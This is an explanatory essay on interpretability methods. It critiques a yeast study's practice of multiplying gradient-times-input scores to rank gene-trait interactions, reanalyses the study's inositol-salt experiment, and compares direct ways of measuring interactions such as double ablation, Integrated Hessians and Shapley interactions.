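To test the pair, Kronström and colleagues grew a yeast mutant that lacks the gene *INO1* and so cannot make its own inositol. This let them control its inositol supply through the growth medium. They combined three inositol concentrations (0.01, 0.05 and 0.25 millimolar) with three salt concentrations (0, 0.3 and 0.6 molar), with six to eight repeats of each combination. An automated laboratory called Eve measured the density of the cultures every 20 minutes for up to 24 hours. The researchers used the area under each growth curve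 as a single measure of growth.

Kronström and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with a separate effect for each inositol level, each salt level and each combination. Adding up their published coefficients gives the estimated growth in all nine conditions, in thousands of area units:

| Salt | Low inositol | Medium inositol | High inositol | Change from low to high inositol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
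| None | 97.3 | 85.5 | 82.7 | −14.6 |
| 0.3 molar | 87.8 | 89.1 | 86.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 molar | 66.7 | 75.8 | 74.8 | +8.1 |

Going from low to high inositol reduced growth by about 15% without salt but raised it by about 12% with the most salt. With low inositol and no salt as the "neither" condition, the four-term interaction is 74.8 − 66.7 − 82.7 + 97.3, or about 22.6 when calculated from the unrounded values.

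The statistical model has four such terms, one for each combination of a higher inositol level with a higher salt level. The two at 0.3 molar salt were not significant (*p* = 0.165 for medium inositol and 0.164 for high), but the two at 0.6 molar were significant (*p* = 0.027 and 0.021).

Kronström and colleagues conclude that inositol "rescued cells from NaCl-induced stress." They suggest that sturdier membranes could protect the cell, since inositol helps build and maintain cell membranes and salt disturbs the balance of water across them.

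The estimates are better evidence for an interaction than for a rescue. Of the 22.6 units of interaction at the highest levels, 14.6 come from inositol reducing growth without salt and 8.1 from inositol improving growth with salt. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 13 units on the difference between two conditions. The improvements with salt, 8.1 at high inositol and 9.1 at medium, are both well within that margin. The slower growth at high inositol without salt was significant (*p* = 0.032), and the membrane explanation does not account for it.

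The evidence for the interaction is also weaker than two significant results might suggest. Testing four terms makes a false positive more likely, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which neither result meets. But the four terms are not independent, because they all use the same "neither" condition, so a joint test is more appropriate. A rough calculation from the published coefficients and intervals, assuming equal group sizes, gives a joint *p* between 0.12 and 0.15.

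Still, a protective effect should be clearest at the highest salt level, which is where both significant terms are, and all four terms have the same sign. Someone who had decided in advance to compare only the extreme levels would have had a single test with *p* = 0.021. The result also does not depend on measuring growth on an additive scale, because the estimated effect of inositol changes direction between no salt and high salt, and taking logarithms of growth would not remove that reversal.

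### Why multiply at all

The best argument for the method is how little computation it needs. Suppose each of the two deleted genes has 50 traits, which makes 2,500 cross-gene pairs. Gradient × input scores all 100 traits with one forward and one backward pass through the network, and multiplying those scores gives a score for each pair. Measuring the four-term interaction by ablation would take 2,601 runs: one with every trait present, 100 with one trait removed, and 2,500 with two removed. Over the whole screen, ablation would take about 26 billion runs, while gradient × input would take ten million forward passes and ten million backward passes.

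The output is also easy to read. Many attribution methods return scores for pixels or for positions in an embedding, which an expert has to interpret. Here, each item names two relations and two things, such as "uses inositol" and "resists sodium chloride". A biologist can judge at once whether a pair makes sense and what it would take to test it. This readability comes from the knowledge graph. A network trained on DNA sequence might predict growth better but give far less readable explanations.

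A ranking used for screening can also be useful when most of its pairs are false leads. If one pair in a hundred interacts, testing a list on which one in ten does would take a tenth as many experiments per discovery. On this view, it matters little whether the product equals the interaction in the model, as long as real interactions are more common at the top of the list than in the rest. The experiment establishes whether a pair interacts, and a false lead takes up only a little laboratory time.

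The inositol result is consistent with this. Kronström points out that the graph did not explicitly encode the interaction or include the role of inositol in cell membranes. The procedure thus led from facts about separate genes to a combination for which the experimenters then found some support in living cells.

### How much one experiment can establish

The screening argument depends on real interactions being more common at the top of the list than in the rest, and testing a single pair cannot establish that. If half of all combinations of a nutrient and a stress would produce a significant interaction term in this kind of assay, a random ranking would pass the test half the time. The true proportion could be much lower, which would make the result more impressive, but Kronström and colleagues did not test a low-ranked pair for comparison. Doing so with the same design would have needed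 about one more 96-well plate, since nine conditions with six to eight repeats each take up 54 to 72 wells.

Because of how this pair was chosen, it was also more likely to succeed than a random entry. Human judgement shaped the choice through the nutrient filter and the laboratory constraints, and Kronström and colleagues acknowledge that the filter biases the kind of hypothesis that comes out. Kronström adds that the interaction "may not be novel from a biological perspective". That counts in favour of the ranking, which recovered a plausible interaction that was not explicit in the graph, but a biologist might also have expected a positive result without any model.

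The hypothesis was also loose, because it predicted that inositol use and salt resistance would interact but not in which direction. The two links in the chosen pair do not specify whether the trait is increased or decreased, although the graph has separate link types for those cases. A finding that extra inositol made salt stress worse would therefore have confirmed the hypothesis too.

The experiment also did not directly test what the model predicts. The model predicts the effect of deleting two genes in a standard medium, but the experiment grew a single strain with one deletion in nine different media. The link between a gene with a recorded effect on inositol use and a supply of inositol comes from biological intuition rather than from the model.

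A more direct test would be to delete one gene linked to inositol use and another linked to salt resistance, then check whether the double mutant's fitness differs from the product of the two single-mutant values. The 2016 screen already contains many such double mutants. Researchers could compare them with double mutants whose deleted genes are linked to low-ranked pairs of traits, using genes held out of training so that the model had not been fitted to their growth.

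*Dyport* (Tyagin and Safro, 2024) addresses the problem of small samples in a related field, automated biomedical hypothesis generation. Developers there often test whether a system can rediscover a few famous findings, such as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Tyagin and Safro object that this gives very few validation cases, many of them decades old. A common alternative, time-slicing, is to train the system on what was known before a certain date and test it on later discoveries. This produces many test cases without laboratory work, but it treats trivial and important discoveries alike.

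To separate the two, Tyagin and Safro weight each connection by its later influence. They train a model to predict which links will appear in a graph of biomedical concepts in the following year, then use integrated gradients to score how much each existing link contributed to those predictions. These scores form part of the weight. The method scores links one at a time rather than in pairs, but its evaluation could be adapted to pairs. Researchers could build the yeast graph from records available up to some year, rank the trait pairs, and count how many high-ranked and low-ranked pairs were reported as interacting in later papers.

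Kronström and colleagues call their result "only an initial proof of concept" and say that judging the method's reliability will take substantially more extensive evaluation. They also want experts to rate future hypotheses for novelty and scientific interest, because a real interaction may not be worth knowing about.

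## The case for measuring interactions directly

Gradient × input can produce the same scores for two models even when the inputs interact in only one of them. For example, at *u* = *v* = 1, each input scores 1 in both *u* + *v* and *uv*, and setting either input to zero lowers the output of either function by 1. Yet the four-term interaction is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product. Because the scores are identical, no calculation using only them can distinguish the two functions.

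In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) give the example of a bike rental model that responds more strongly to wind at some temperatures than at others. Wind and temperature each get a score, but these scores do not show that the effect of wind depends on temperature. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero.

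Low scores can hide interactions too. MacLeod and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises French sentences. Replacing any one word of a long sentence with an English word barely changes the output, because the other words are still French, so each word gets a low score when tested alone. Replacing every word changes the output completely.

### Double ablation

Double ablation applies the four-term difference to inputs *i* and *j* of a whole example:

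*f*(all) − *f*(without *i*) − *f*(without *j*) + *f*(without both)

Different pairs share many of these runs. With *n* inputs, measuring every pair takes one run on the full example, *n* runs with one input removed, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 runs with two removed. For 1,000 inputs, that is 500,501 runs per example.

The result can depend on the other inputs, which all stay in place. For *f* = *uvw*, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the interaction between *u* and *v* is 1 if *w* stays at 1, but 0 if *w* is also set to zero. ArchDetect, the detection method in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), therefore measures the interaction in both contexts, squares each result and averages the two. In the paper's tests, adding the second context changed much of the list of top pairs.

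An interaction is also different from a joint contribution, which ArchDetect's companion method, ArchAttribute, measures. *H-Sets* (2026) defines ArchAttribute as the output with only a chosen group of inputs present, minus the output at the baseline. For 3*u* + 2*v* at (1, 1), the pair scores 5, although the two inputs do not interact.

MacLeod and colleagues avoid a fixed baseline by replacing inputs with values drawn from the data and averaging the results. For the function *xy*, they get this interaction between the particular values *x*₀ and *y*₀:

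(*x*₀ − mean of *x*) · (*y*₀ − mean of *y*) − covariance of *x* and *y*

It is large when *x* and *y* are both unusually high, or both unusually low, beyond what their ordinary correlation explains. The same method works for any function of two inputs and gives zero when the function is linear.

### Second derivatives

Calculus offers a way to estimate interactions without removing anything. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, and its entry for *i* and *j* measures how much the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. For small changes *a* and *b* to the two inputs, the four-term difference is approximately *a* · *b* times that entry. Extending the estimate all the way to zero, as gradient × input does for single features, gives Hessian × inputs:

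*xᵢ* · *xⱼ* · ∂²*f*/∂*xᵢ*∂*xⱼ*

For *uv* the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the estimate is exact. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues define an interaction as the second derivative itself. In their example, *x*₁ sin(*x*₂) + cos(*x*₃), the second derivative with respect to *x*₁ and *x*₂ is cos(*x*₂), which is usually nonzero, while every second derivative that pairs *x*₃ with another input is zero.

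Computing the Hessian takes less compute than double ablation. Differentiating one component of the gradient gives a whole row of the Hessian, so *n* extra backward passes cover all pairs.

The method fails on ordinary ReLU networks, however. Consider

*f* = ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1.5)

at *u* = *v* = 1. With both inputs present the output is 0.5. With either input or both at zero, the sum inside the ReLU is negative and the output is 0. The four-term difference is therefore 0.5, and the whole output is interaction. But the gradient is (1, 1) wherever *u* + *v* exceeds 1.5 and (0, 0) wherever it falls short. It is constant on each side of the line *u* + *v* = 1.5, so the Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line itself, where it does not exist. Hessian × inputs gives 0.

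The same happens in any network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear, so all of its interactions come from the bends where the linear pieces meet. A second derivative taken within a piece is zero, whatever the network has learned.

The usual remedy is to round off the bends. Lerman and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU in their regression models. Another common replacement is SoftPlus:

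SoftPlus(*z*) = ln(1 + *e*^(β*z*)) / β

A larger β makes the curve follow the ReLU more closely. Smoothing alone does not solve the problem, because the second derivative depends on how much smoothing the user chooses. In the example above, Hessian × inputs is 0.39 with β = 2, 0.07 with β = 10 and practically zero with β = 100. The interaction barely changes between the last two settings, but the curvature shrinks into a narrow strip that does not include the point (1, 1).

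### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with this by measuring curvature along a whole path. They observe that the integrated gradients score of feature *i* is itself a function of the input, so integrated gradients can explain that score in turn. Applying the method twice gives the share of feature *i*'s score that comes from feature *j*. With baseline *x*′, and for *i* ≠ *j*, the result is

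Γ*ᵢⱼ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)(*xⱼ* − *x*′*ⱼ*) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²*f*/∂*xᵢ*∂*xⱼ* (*x*′ + αβ(*x* − *x*′)) dα dβ

Here α and β are positions along the path, and this β is unrelated to the sharpness of SoftPlus. The score for a feature paired with itself, Γᵢᵢ, has an extra first-derivative term and is that feature's main effect.

Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus only when computing the explanation, so the network needs no retraining. Their paper prints the exponent in SoftPlus with the wrong sign. In the ReLU example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the bend three-quarters of the way along. As SoftPlus becomes sharper, Γ*ᵤᵥ* approaches 0.108 rather than 0.

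The method carries over the axioms of integrated gradients and extends the sum rule to pairs. All the Γ values, including the main effects, add up to the change in output from the baseline. In addition, Γ*ᵢⱼ* equals Γ*ⱼᵢ*, and if a feature interacts with no other feature, its main effect equals its integrated gradients score.

The method can satisfy these axioms and still disagree with double ablation. In the ReLU example, the two main effects are 0.142 each and the pair's two entries are 0.108 each. These add up to 0.5 as required, but the pair receives only 0.216. For *uv* at (1, 1), all four entries are ¼, so the method counts half of a pure product as main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that a function consisting only of an interaction between two features should naturally have no main effects. They also point out that no existing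 method satisfies every proposed axiom, so the choice of method has to depend on what the user wants to know.

Janizek and colleagues show what the extra computation reveals using the "exclusive or" function, which is high when exactly one of two features is on. The output is the same whether both features are on or both are off, and integrated gradients gives both features zero in either case. When both are on, Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 5.48 and each of the pair's two interaction entries −5.48, which shows that each feature would raise the output alone but that they cancel together.

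They also compared Integrated Hessians with six other methods on simulated data. Each dataset had ten random features, and the label was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. For each method, they removed the interactions it ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how quickly the error rose. Across five kinds of interaction, including products and maxima, Integrated Hessians matched the methods based on Shapley values and beat the rest. The Shapley calculation was far slower, and they estimated that even with sampling it would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features each.

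In a test closer to the yeast study's purpose, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia patients' cells responded to pairs of drugs. Single-feature scores ranked the drug venetoclax as the most important input, but its effect varied from sample to sample. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with artemisinin. Separate data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than their individual effects would suggest (*p* = 0.00023).

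Estimating the integral takes many points along the path. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 were enough for most problems and fewer than 300 for all of them. Smoothing the network reduces the number of points needed, but heavy smoothing also changes the function the user is trying to explain.

Butler and colleagues extend the idea beyond pairs. They treat attribution to feature *i* as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another, and apply such operators as many times as needed. Applying three of them gives scores for triples, and adding up the triples over one feature recovers the scores for pairs. To test this, they sampled 500 points from

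3*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₅*x*₆ + *x*₆*x*₇*x*₈

added noise, and fitted a model. The second- and third-order scores recovered the interactions in the formula. Second-order scores alone would be ambiguous, because a three-way product also produces nonzero scores for its pairs. With a zero baseline and all inputs at 1, 3*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ gives ⅓ to each of the nine ordered pairs of its features, including each feature paired with itself.

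### Shapley interactions on graphs

Double ablation requires a choice about which other inputs to leave in place. The Shapley interaction index avoids this by averaging over every possibility:

average over *T* of [*f*(*T*, *i*, *j*) − *f*(*T*, *i*) − *f*(*T*, *j*) + *f*(*T*)]

Each *T* is a set of other inputs that keep their real values while the rest are set to the baseline. Each size of *T* gets the same total weight, split equally among the sets of that size. For *u* and *v* in *uvw*, the interaction is 0 when *T* is empty and 1 when *T* contains *w*, so the index is their average, ½.

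The number of sets doubles with every added input, so twenty inputs require about a million runs and thirty require about a billion. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these runs by using the way information travels through a graph.

Each round of message passing carries information one link further, so a node's vector depends only on nodes within a limited range. Masking a node outside that range cannot change the vector, so a group of nodes can interact in it only if the whole group lies within range. If the network then adds or averages the node vectors and applies one linear layer, its output is a sum of contributions from individual nodes, and summing creates no new interactions. A group that does not fit within any single node's range therefore has an interaction of exactly zero.

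For example, in a chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D, with one round of message passing, B's range is A, B and C, and C's range is B, C and D. No node's range contains both A and D, so they cannot interact. Of the 16 possible sets of nodes, only 12 fit within a single node's range, and running the model on those 12 is enough to compute every interaction exactly.

GraphSHAP-IQ, the algorithm that Fumagalli and colleagues built on this result, saves much more on real graphs. For a molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. The network had correctly classified the molecule as likely to cause mutations, and the interactions highlighted its nitrogen dioxide groups, which chemists know cause mutations. In a molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction involved all six carbon atoms of the ring, so a search limited to pairs would have missed it.

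The method has two limits that matter for the yeast model. First, it requires a linear final stage. When Fumagalli and colleagues used a small neural network instead, interactions appeared between nodes that shared no range. The yeast model also ends in such a network, so the guarantee does not apply. Second, the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of a node's range. A node with 50 neighbours has more than 10¹⁵ sets of nodes within its range after a single round.

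### Models that join two encoders

Some models process two inputs separately and compare the results. An encoder turns each input into a vector, and the output is the dot product of the two vectors, meaning the sum of their products dimension by dimension:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = Σ*ₖ gₖ*(*a*) · *hₖ*(*b*)

Search engines use such models to match queries with documents. Their structure makes second derivatives easy to compute, because the derivative for one feature from each input splits into first derivatives:

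∂²*f*/∂*aᵢ*∂*bⱼ* = Σ*ₖ* (∂*gₖ*/∂*aᵢ*) · (∂*hₖ*/∂*bⱼ*)

Hessian × inputs does not vanish even when both encoders consist of ReLUs, because the model multiplies the encoders' outputs. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, show that the method then amounts to computing gradient × input scores for each dimension of each encoder, multiplying them across the two inputs, and adding the results over dimensions. With *h* dimensions, that takes 2*h* gradient computations. If the encoders have no biases, the values for all pairs add up to the output.

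However, gradients in deep networks can be very noisy, which makes Hessian × inputs noisy too. Eberle and colleagues therefore replaced gradient × input with layer-wise relevance propagation, using a parameter γ that gives positive weights extra influence. They call the resulting method BiLRP. With γ = 0, it is identical to Hessian × inputs.

To check the methods against known answers, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count matching digits between two six-digit sequences. The correct explanation links each digit only to its matches. Hessian × inputs came close but gave negative values to some pairs that should have scored zero. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed much of this error.

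Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, started from the four-term difference, with a neutral reference text in place of each absent input. They rewrote it as an integral of second derivatives, which splits into one path integral per encoder. To score a pair of features, the user averages each encoder's first derivatives along its path, multiplies the two encoders' averages together, sums over dimensions, and multiplies by each feature's difference from its reference value. The scores for all pairs add up to the four-term difference for the two whole inputs, apart from numerical error in the integrals.

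That error can be large. When Möller and colleagues explained one model's output in terms of a late layer, 50 steps were enough. An earlier layer took 1,000 steps, and for the earliest layers the error had not started to shrink after 2,500. The researchers also had to modify and retrain their models so that a reference text always produced a score of zero, which lowered their best model's accuracy by 1.7 points on a standard similarity test.

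Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) removed the need for retraining by accepting a score that is only approximately zero, in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*. (Lucas Möller is the first author of both papers.) They applied the method to CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. For a word naming an object, the image patch with the highest value fell inside the object's outline 79% of the time on one dataset. The figure was 55% for a simpler gradient method and at most 38% for multiplying the word and patch vectors directly. About two-thirds of the values linking a word to a different object in the image were negative, so mismatches often lower a caption's score.

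Both derivations require the encoders to be independent and the output to be a plain dot product. The yeast model meets neither requirement, because it computes both gene vectors from one graph and passes their product through another network. If that network uses ReLUs, the Hessian formula still works at a single point once each dimension's term is multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that dimension. But the result leaves out any interaction that comes from bends in the final network, as in the ReLU example.

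### Changing one input and rescoring another

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, combine ablation with attribution. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, scores all the inputs, changes input *i*, and scores them again. The interaction of *j* with *i* is the difference:

score of *j* in the original − score of *j* after changing *i*

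If the score of *j* were its ablation effect, this would be exactly the four-term difference. A gradient-based score gives an approximation that takes much less computation. A single backward pass rescores every *j*, so *n* inputs take *n* + 1 passes instead of roughly *n*²/2 runs.

The method also works on ReLU networks, because the change to input *i* can move the network across a bend. The measures still disagree about the size of an interaction, as they do here at *u* = *v* = 1 with a baseline of zero:

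| Measure | *u* + *v* | *uv* | ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double ablation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hessian × inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians, both entries, sharp SoftPlus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Interaction map with gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Greenside and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 simulated DNA sequences, each 200 letters long. A third contained both the ELF1 and SIX5 patterns and formed the positive class. The rest contained only one of them. Other patterns appeared at random in all the sequences. A network learned to separate the classes perfectly, and among all pairs of patterns, only ELF1 with SIX5 had high interaction scores. The result held with both DeepLIFT and gradient scores.

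One test on real data used a network that predicts where certain proteins bind to DNA. The binding patterns of GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins known to work together, interacted most strongly when they were fewer than 20 letters apart, although some pairs interacted at about 70.

Janizek and colleagues object that the method suits only inputs with few possible values, such as DNA letters, because the user must choose what to change an input to. A link in a knowledge graph is either present or absent, so it meets that condition.

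### Cost, odd inputs and baselines

Researchers who multiply scores can accept much of this argument and still reply that direct measurement costs too much. These are rough costs for the earlier example of a double deletion with 50 traits per gene:

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Single-input gradient × input | 1 backward pass |
| Hessian × inputs | 50 second-derivative passes |
| Interaction map | 51 backward passes |
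| Integrated Hessians with 50 path points | 2,500 second-derivative passes |
| Double ablation | 2,601 forward runs |
| Exact Shapley interactions | about 10³⁰ forward runs |

Few laboratories would have enough computing power for the whole screen if each of its 26 billion ablations required running the full network on a graph with nearly 300,000 nodes.

For a model built like the yeast one, this overstates the computation needed. Removing a trait from one gene usually leaves the other gene's vector unchanged. With two rounds of message passing, the other vector changes only if the genes share the trait or have a direct link. A researcher could compute each gene's vector once with all its traits and once with each trait removed, and store the results. Kronström and colleagues' graph has about 7,400 genes, so there would be fewer than 400,000 vectors. Each of the 26 billion runs would then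 use only the small final network, which takes about 8,000 multiplications. A modern graphics processor could probably finish the whole calculation in less than a day.

The second reply is that ablation tests the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on, so a large interaction may only show how the network behaves on such inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They mask nodes with average values instead of removing them, because graph networks perform poorly on isolated fragments. The risk is probably smaller when removing one record from a knowledge graph, because databases are incomplete and the network has already trained on many genes with few recorded traits. Blanking a learned embedding is harder to defend, since the resulting vector may not correspond to any possible record.

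Practitioners can also object that every interaction value depends on a baseline. Janizek and colleagues make the result less arbitrary by averaging over many baselines from the training data, a variant they call Expected Hessians. The user still has to choose which data to draw from, but single-input scores have the same problem.

As a compromise, a researcher could keep the fast ranking and use double ablation to check it. For each of the top 100 pairs and 100 random pairs, they could choose 100 deletions in which the pair occurs and run the model four times on each deletion. This would take 80,000 runs, less than 1% of the computation needed to produce the ranking. If 30 of the top pairs and only 3 of the random pairs had a sizeable interaction, such interactions would be about ten times as common among the top pairs. If the two groups had similar results, the ranking would not be finding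 interactions in the model, even if its top pairs seemed plausible.

The random sample should match the top pairs in how often the traits occur. Even then, it gives only a rough estimate of how many interacting pairs the ranking misses. If none of 100 random pairs interacted, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 pairs in a list of a million.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest another check that takes little compute, which is to remove a group of components together and compare the change in output with the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. For a double deletion, a researcher could run the model with nothing removed, with all of the first gene's traits removed, with all of the second gene's traits removed, and with both sets removed. These four runs give the total interaction between the two sets. A large total shows that the model combines the two genes' traits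 non-additively, but it doesn't identify which traits are responsible. A total near zero is harder to interpret, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

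## When does the product of two scores track an interaction?

The product of two gradient × input scores equals the interaction for some functions. For others, the product is large when there is no interaction, or zero when there is one. The table shows six functions with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero.

| Function | Scores of *u* and *v* | Product score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
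| 3*u* + 2*v* | 3 and 2 | 6 | 0 |
| *uv* | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 + 2*u*)(1 + *v*) | 4 and 3 | 12 | 2 |
| min(*u* + *v*, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(*u*, 2*v*) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *u* + *v* − 2*uv* | −1 and −1 | 1 | −2 |

In the function 3*u* + 2*v*, both inputs matter, so the product of their scores is high, but neither input changes the effect of the other. Better single-input scores would not help, because gradient × input, integrated gradients and ablation all give the correct scores of 3 and 2 when *u* = *v* = 1.

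In min(*u* + *v*, 1), either input alone produces the full output. When both are present, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, as they would be if the model ignored both inputs. Two genes that can stand in for each other would produce this pattern. The next function, min(*u*, 2*v*), is a bottleneck, like a cell that needs two nutrients and grows only as fast as the scarcer one allows. Here *u* is the limiting input, so *v* has a gradient of zero, even though removing *v* would reduce the output to zero.

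The last function is "exclusive or", the example that Janizek and colleagues used. Its product score is positive, but its interaction is negative. Integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero here, so their product would also be zero. The yeast procedure accepts any attribution method, but switching methods would change the errors without removing them.

### One multiplication

The product score does work for a model that computes one quantity from each gene and multiplies the two. Write the model as *f* = *A*(*u*)*B*(*v*), with *A*′ and *B*′ for the derivatives. The score of *u* is *uA*′*B* and the score of *v* is *vAB*′, so

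product score = (*uA*′*B*)(*vAB*′) = *AB* · (*uvA*′*B*′) = *f* · (Hessian × inputs)

The same holds if *A* and *B* each depend on several traits. Within one example, *f* is the same for every pair, so the product scores rank the cross-gene pairs in the same order as Hessian × inputs does. For instance, if *A* = 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, *B* = 3*v*₁ + *v*₂, and all inputs are 1, the output is 3 · 4 = 12. The scores are 8 and 4 for the first gene's traits and 9 and 3 for the second's.

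| Pair | Product score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₁, *v*₁ | 72 | 6 |
| *u*₂, *v*₁ | 36 | 3 |
| *u*₁, *v*₂ | 24 | 2 |
| *u*₂, *v*₂ | 12 | 1 |

Each product score is 12 times the interaction. If the output were negative, the product scores would rank the interactions in reverse order. If *A* were *u*₁ − *u*₂, the output and every cross-gene product would be zero, but the interactions would not.

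The rule covers only pairs with one trait from each gene. The scores of *u*₁ and *u*₂ have a product of 32, although the two traits don't interact. The yeast procedure avoids this mistake because it never pairs traits from the same gene. The rule also fails if the model adds separate effects to the multiplication. For *uv* + 3*u* + 2*v* at *u* = *v* = 1, the scores are 4 and 3, so their product is 12, but the interaction is 1.

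The factor *f* also matters when a researcher sums products over many examples. For the same interaction, a double mutant with a predicted fitness of 0.2 gets a fifth of the weight of one with a predicted fitness of 1. The sum therefore gives the least weight to very sick mutants, where the most harmful combinations should appear.

Multiplication is a special case of a wider class of models, in which the inputs combine in a single sum that then passes through a curve φ:

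*f* = φ(*a*(*u*) + *b*(*v*))

Both measures contain the factor *ua*′ · *vb*′. The product score multiplies it by φ′², and Hessian × inputs multiplies it by φ″. Hessian × inputs divided by the product score is therefore φ″/φ′², which is the same for every pair on one example. For a sum, φ″ is zero and there is no interaction. For multiplication of positive quantities, φ is the exponential function, and the ratio is 1/*f*. If φ flattens out, as a square root does, φ″ is negative, and a positive product score goes with a negative interaction.

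Every model in this class ranks pairs correctly up to sign, because the size of each interaction depends only on how strong the two inputs are separately. This limits what a biologist can learn, since no trait has a particular partner.

### Several channels

When a model has two multiplications, an input can interact with some of the other gene's inputs and not others, and the product of two scores may not show which. With *f* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ and all inputs at 1, every score is 1, so all four cross-gene pairs have a product score of 1. Only two of these pairs interact, *u*₁ with *v*₁ and *u*₂ with *v*₂.

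The yeast model has 128 such channels, one for each number in a gene's vector. Let *pₖ* and *qₖ* be the numbers in channel *k* for the two genes. Take one trait of each gene, and assume that each trait affects only its own gene's vector. Let *aₖ* be the first trait's gradient × input score for *pₖ*, and *bₖ* the second trait's score for *qₖ*. If the model simply added up the channels, the two measures would be

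product score = (Σ*ₖ aₖqₖ*)(Σ*ₘ pₘbₘ*) = Σ*ₖ*Σ*ₘ aₖqₖpₘbₘ*

Hessian × inputs = Σ*ₖ aₖbₖ*

In the double sum, the terms with *k* = *m* equal *aₖbₖ* · *pₖqₖ*, which is a channel's interaction times that channel's output, as in the single multiplication. All the other terms multiply the first trait's effect in one channel by the second trait's effect in a different channel, which the model never does. In the two-channel example, such a term gives *u*₁ and *v*₂ their score of 1.

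With 128 channels, there are 128 matched terms and 16,256 cross-channel terms. If every term has size 1 and a random sign, the matched terms typically add up to about 11 in size and the cross-channel terms to about 127. A trained network's signs are not random, so the real proportions could be better or worse.

The yeast model does not simply add up the channels. It feeds the 128 products into a network with 64 hidden units, which can make traits in different channels interact. Call this network *N*, with first derivatives *Nₖ* and second derivatives *Nₖₘ* with respect to the products. Then

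product score = Σ*ₖ*Σ*ₘ NₖNₘ* · *aₖqₖpₘbₘ*

Hessian × inputs = Σ*ₖ Nₖaₖbₖ* + Σ*ₖ*Σ*ₘ Nₖₘ* · *aₖqₖpₘbₘ*

The cross-channel terms now appear in both lines, but with different weights. The weights are proportional if *N* is a single curve applied to one weighted sum of the channels. With 64 hidden units, *N* contains 64 weighted sums, so there is no reason to expect the weights to be proportional. If the units are ReLUs, *Nₖₘ* is zero wherever it exists, and any cross-channel interaction comes from the bends where units switch on or off.

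Even when the final network *N* is simple, the product score can fail to separate stronger interactions from weaker ones. Suppose *N* squares the sum, so that *f* = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂)². When all inputs are 1, the output is 4 and each score is 4, so all four pairs have a product score of 16. Double ablation gives an interaction of 3 for each matched pair and 2 for each mismatched pair. The mismatched pairs have a real interaction because squaring the sum multiplies the two channels together.

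### One table from two lists

These ties follow from multiplying the two scores. For a single double deletion, the product scores form a table with the first gene's traits as rows and the second gene's traits as columns. Each row is the list of the second gene's scores multiplied by the score of that row's trait, so the table has rank one.

With 50 traits per gene, all 2,500 cells of the table are computed from 100 single scores, so multiplying the scores adds no information about which traits interact. If all the scores are positive, the possible partners rank in the same order for every trait of the first gene, and the top pair always combines the top trait of each gene.

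In a rank-one table, the two diagonals of any two-by-two block have the same product. The interactions in the single-multiplication example pass this test, since 6 · 1 = 2 · 3, which is why the product scores could reproduce them. For *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂, one diagonal holds two 1s and the other two 0s, so the products are 1 and 0. No attribution method can therefore supply single scores whose products reproduce that table.

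### Interactions on the geneticists' scale

Even when the product score matches the interaction in the model, a geneticist may see no interaction. The supplement to the 2016 yeast screen, *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, defines the genetic interaction ε as a departure from multiplied fitnesses. With *W*₁ and *W*₂ for the fitnesses of the single mutants and *W*₁₂ for that of the double mutant,

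*W*₁₂ = *W*₁ · *W*₂ + ε

Substituting this into the four-term difference gives

*W*₁₂ − *W*₁ − *W*₂ + 1 = ε + (1 − *W*₁)(1 − *W*₂)

The four-term difference equals ε plus the product of the two single fitness losses. In the earlier example, the single fitnesses are 0.8 and 0.5 and the double-mutant fitness is 0.4, so ε is 0 and the four-term difference is the product of the losses, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

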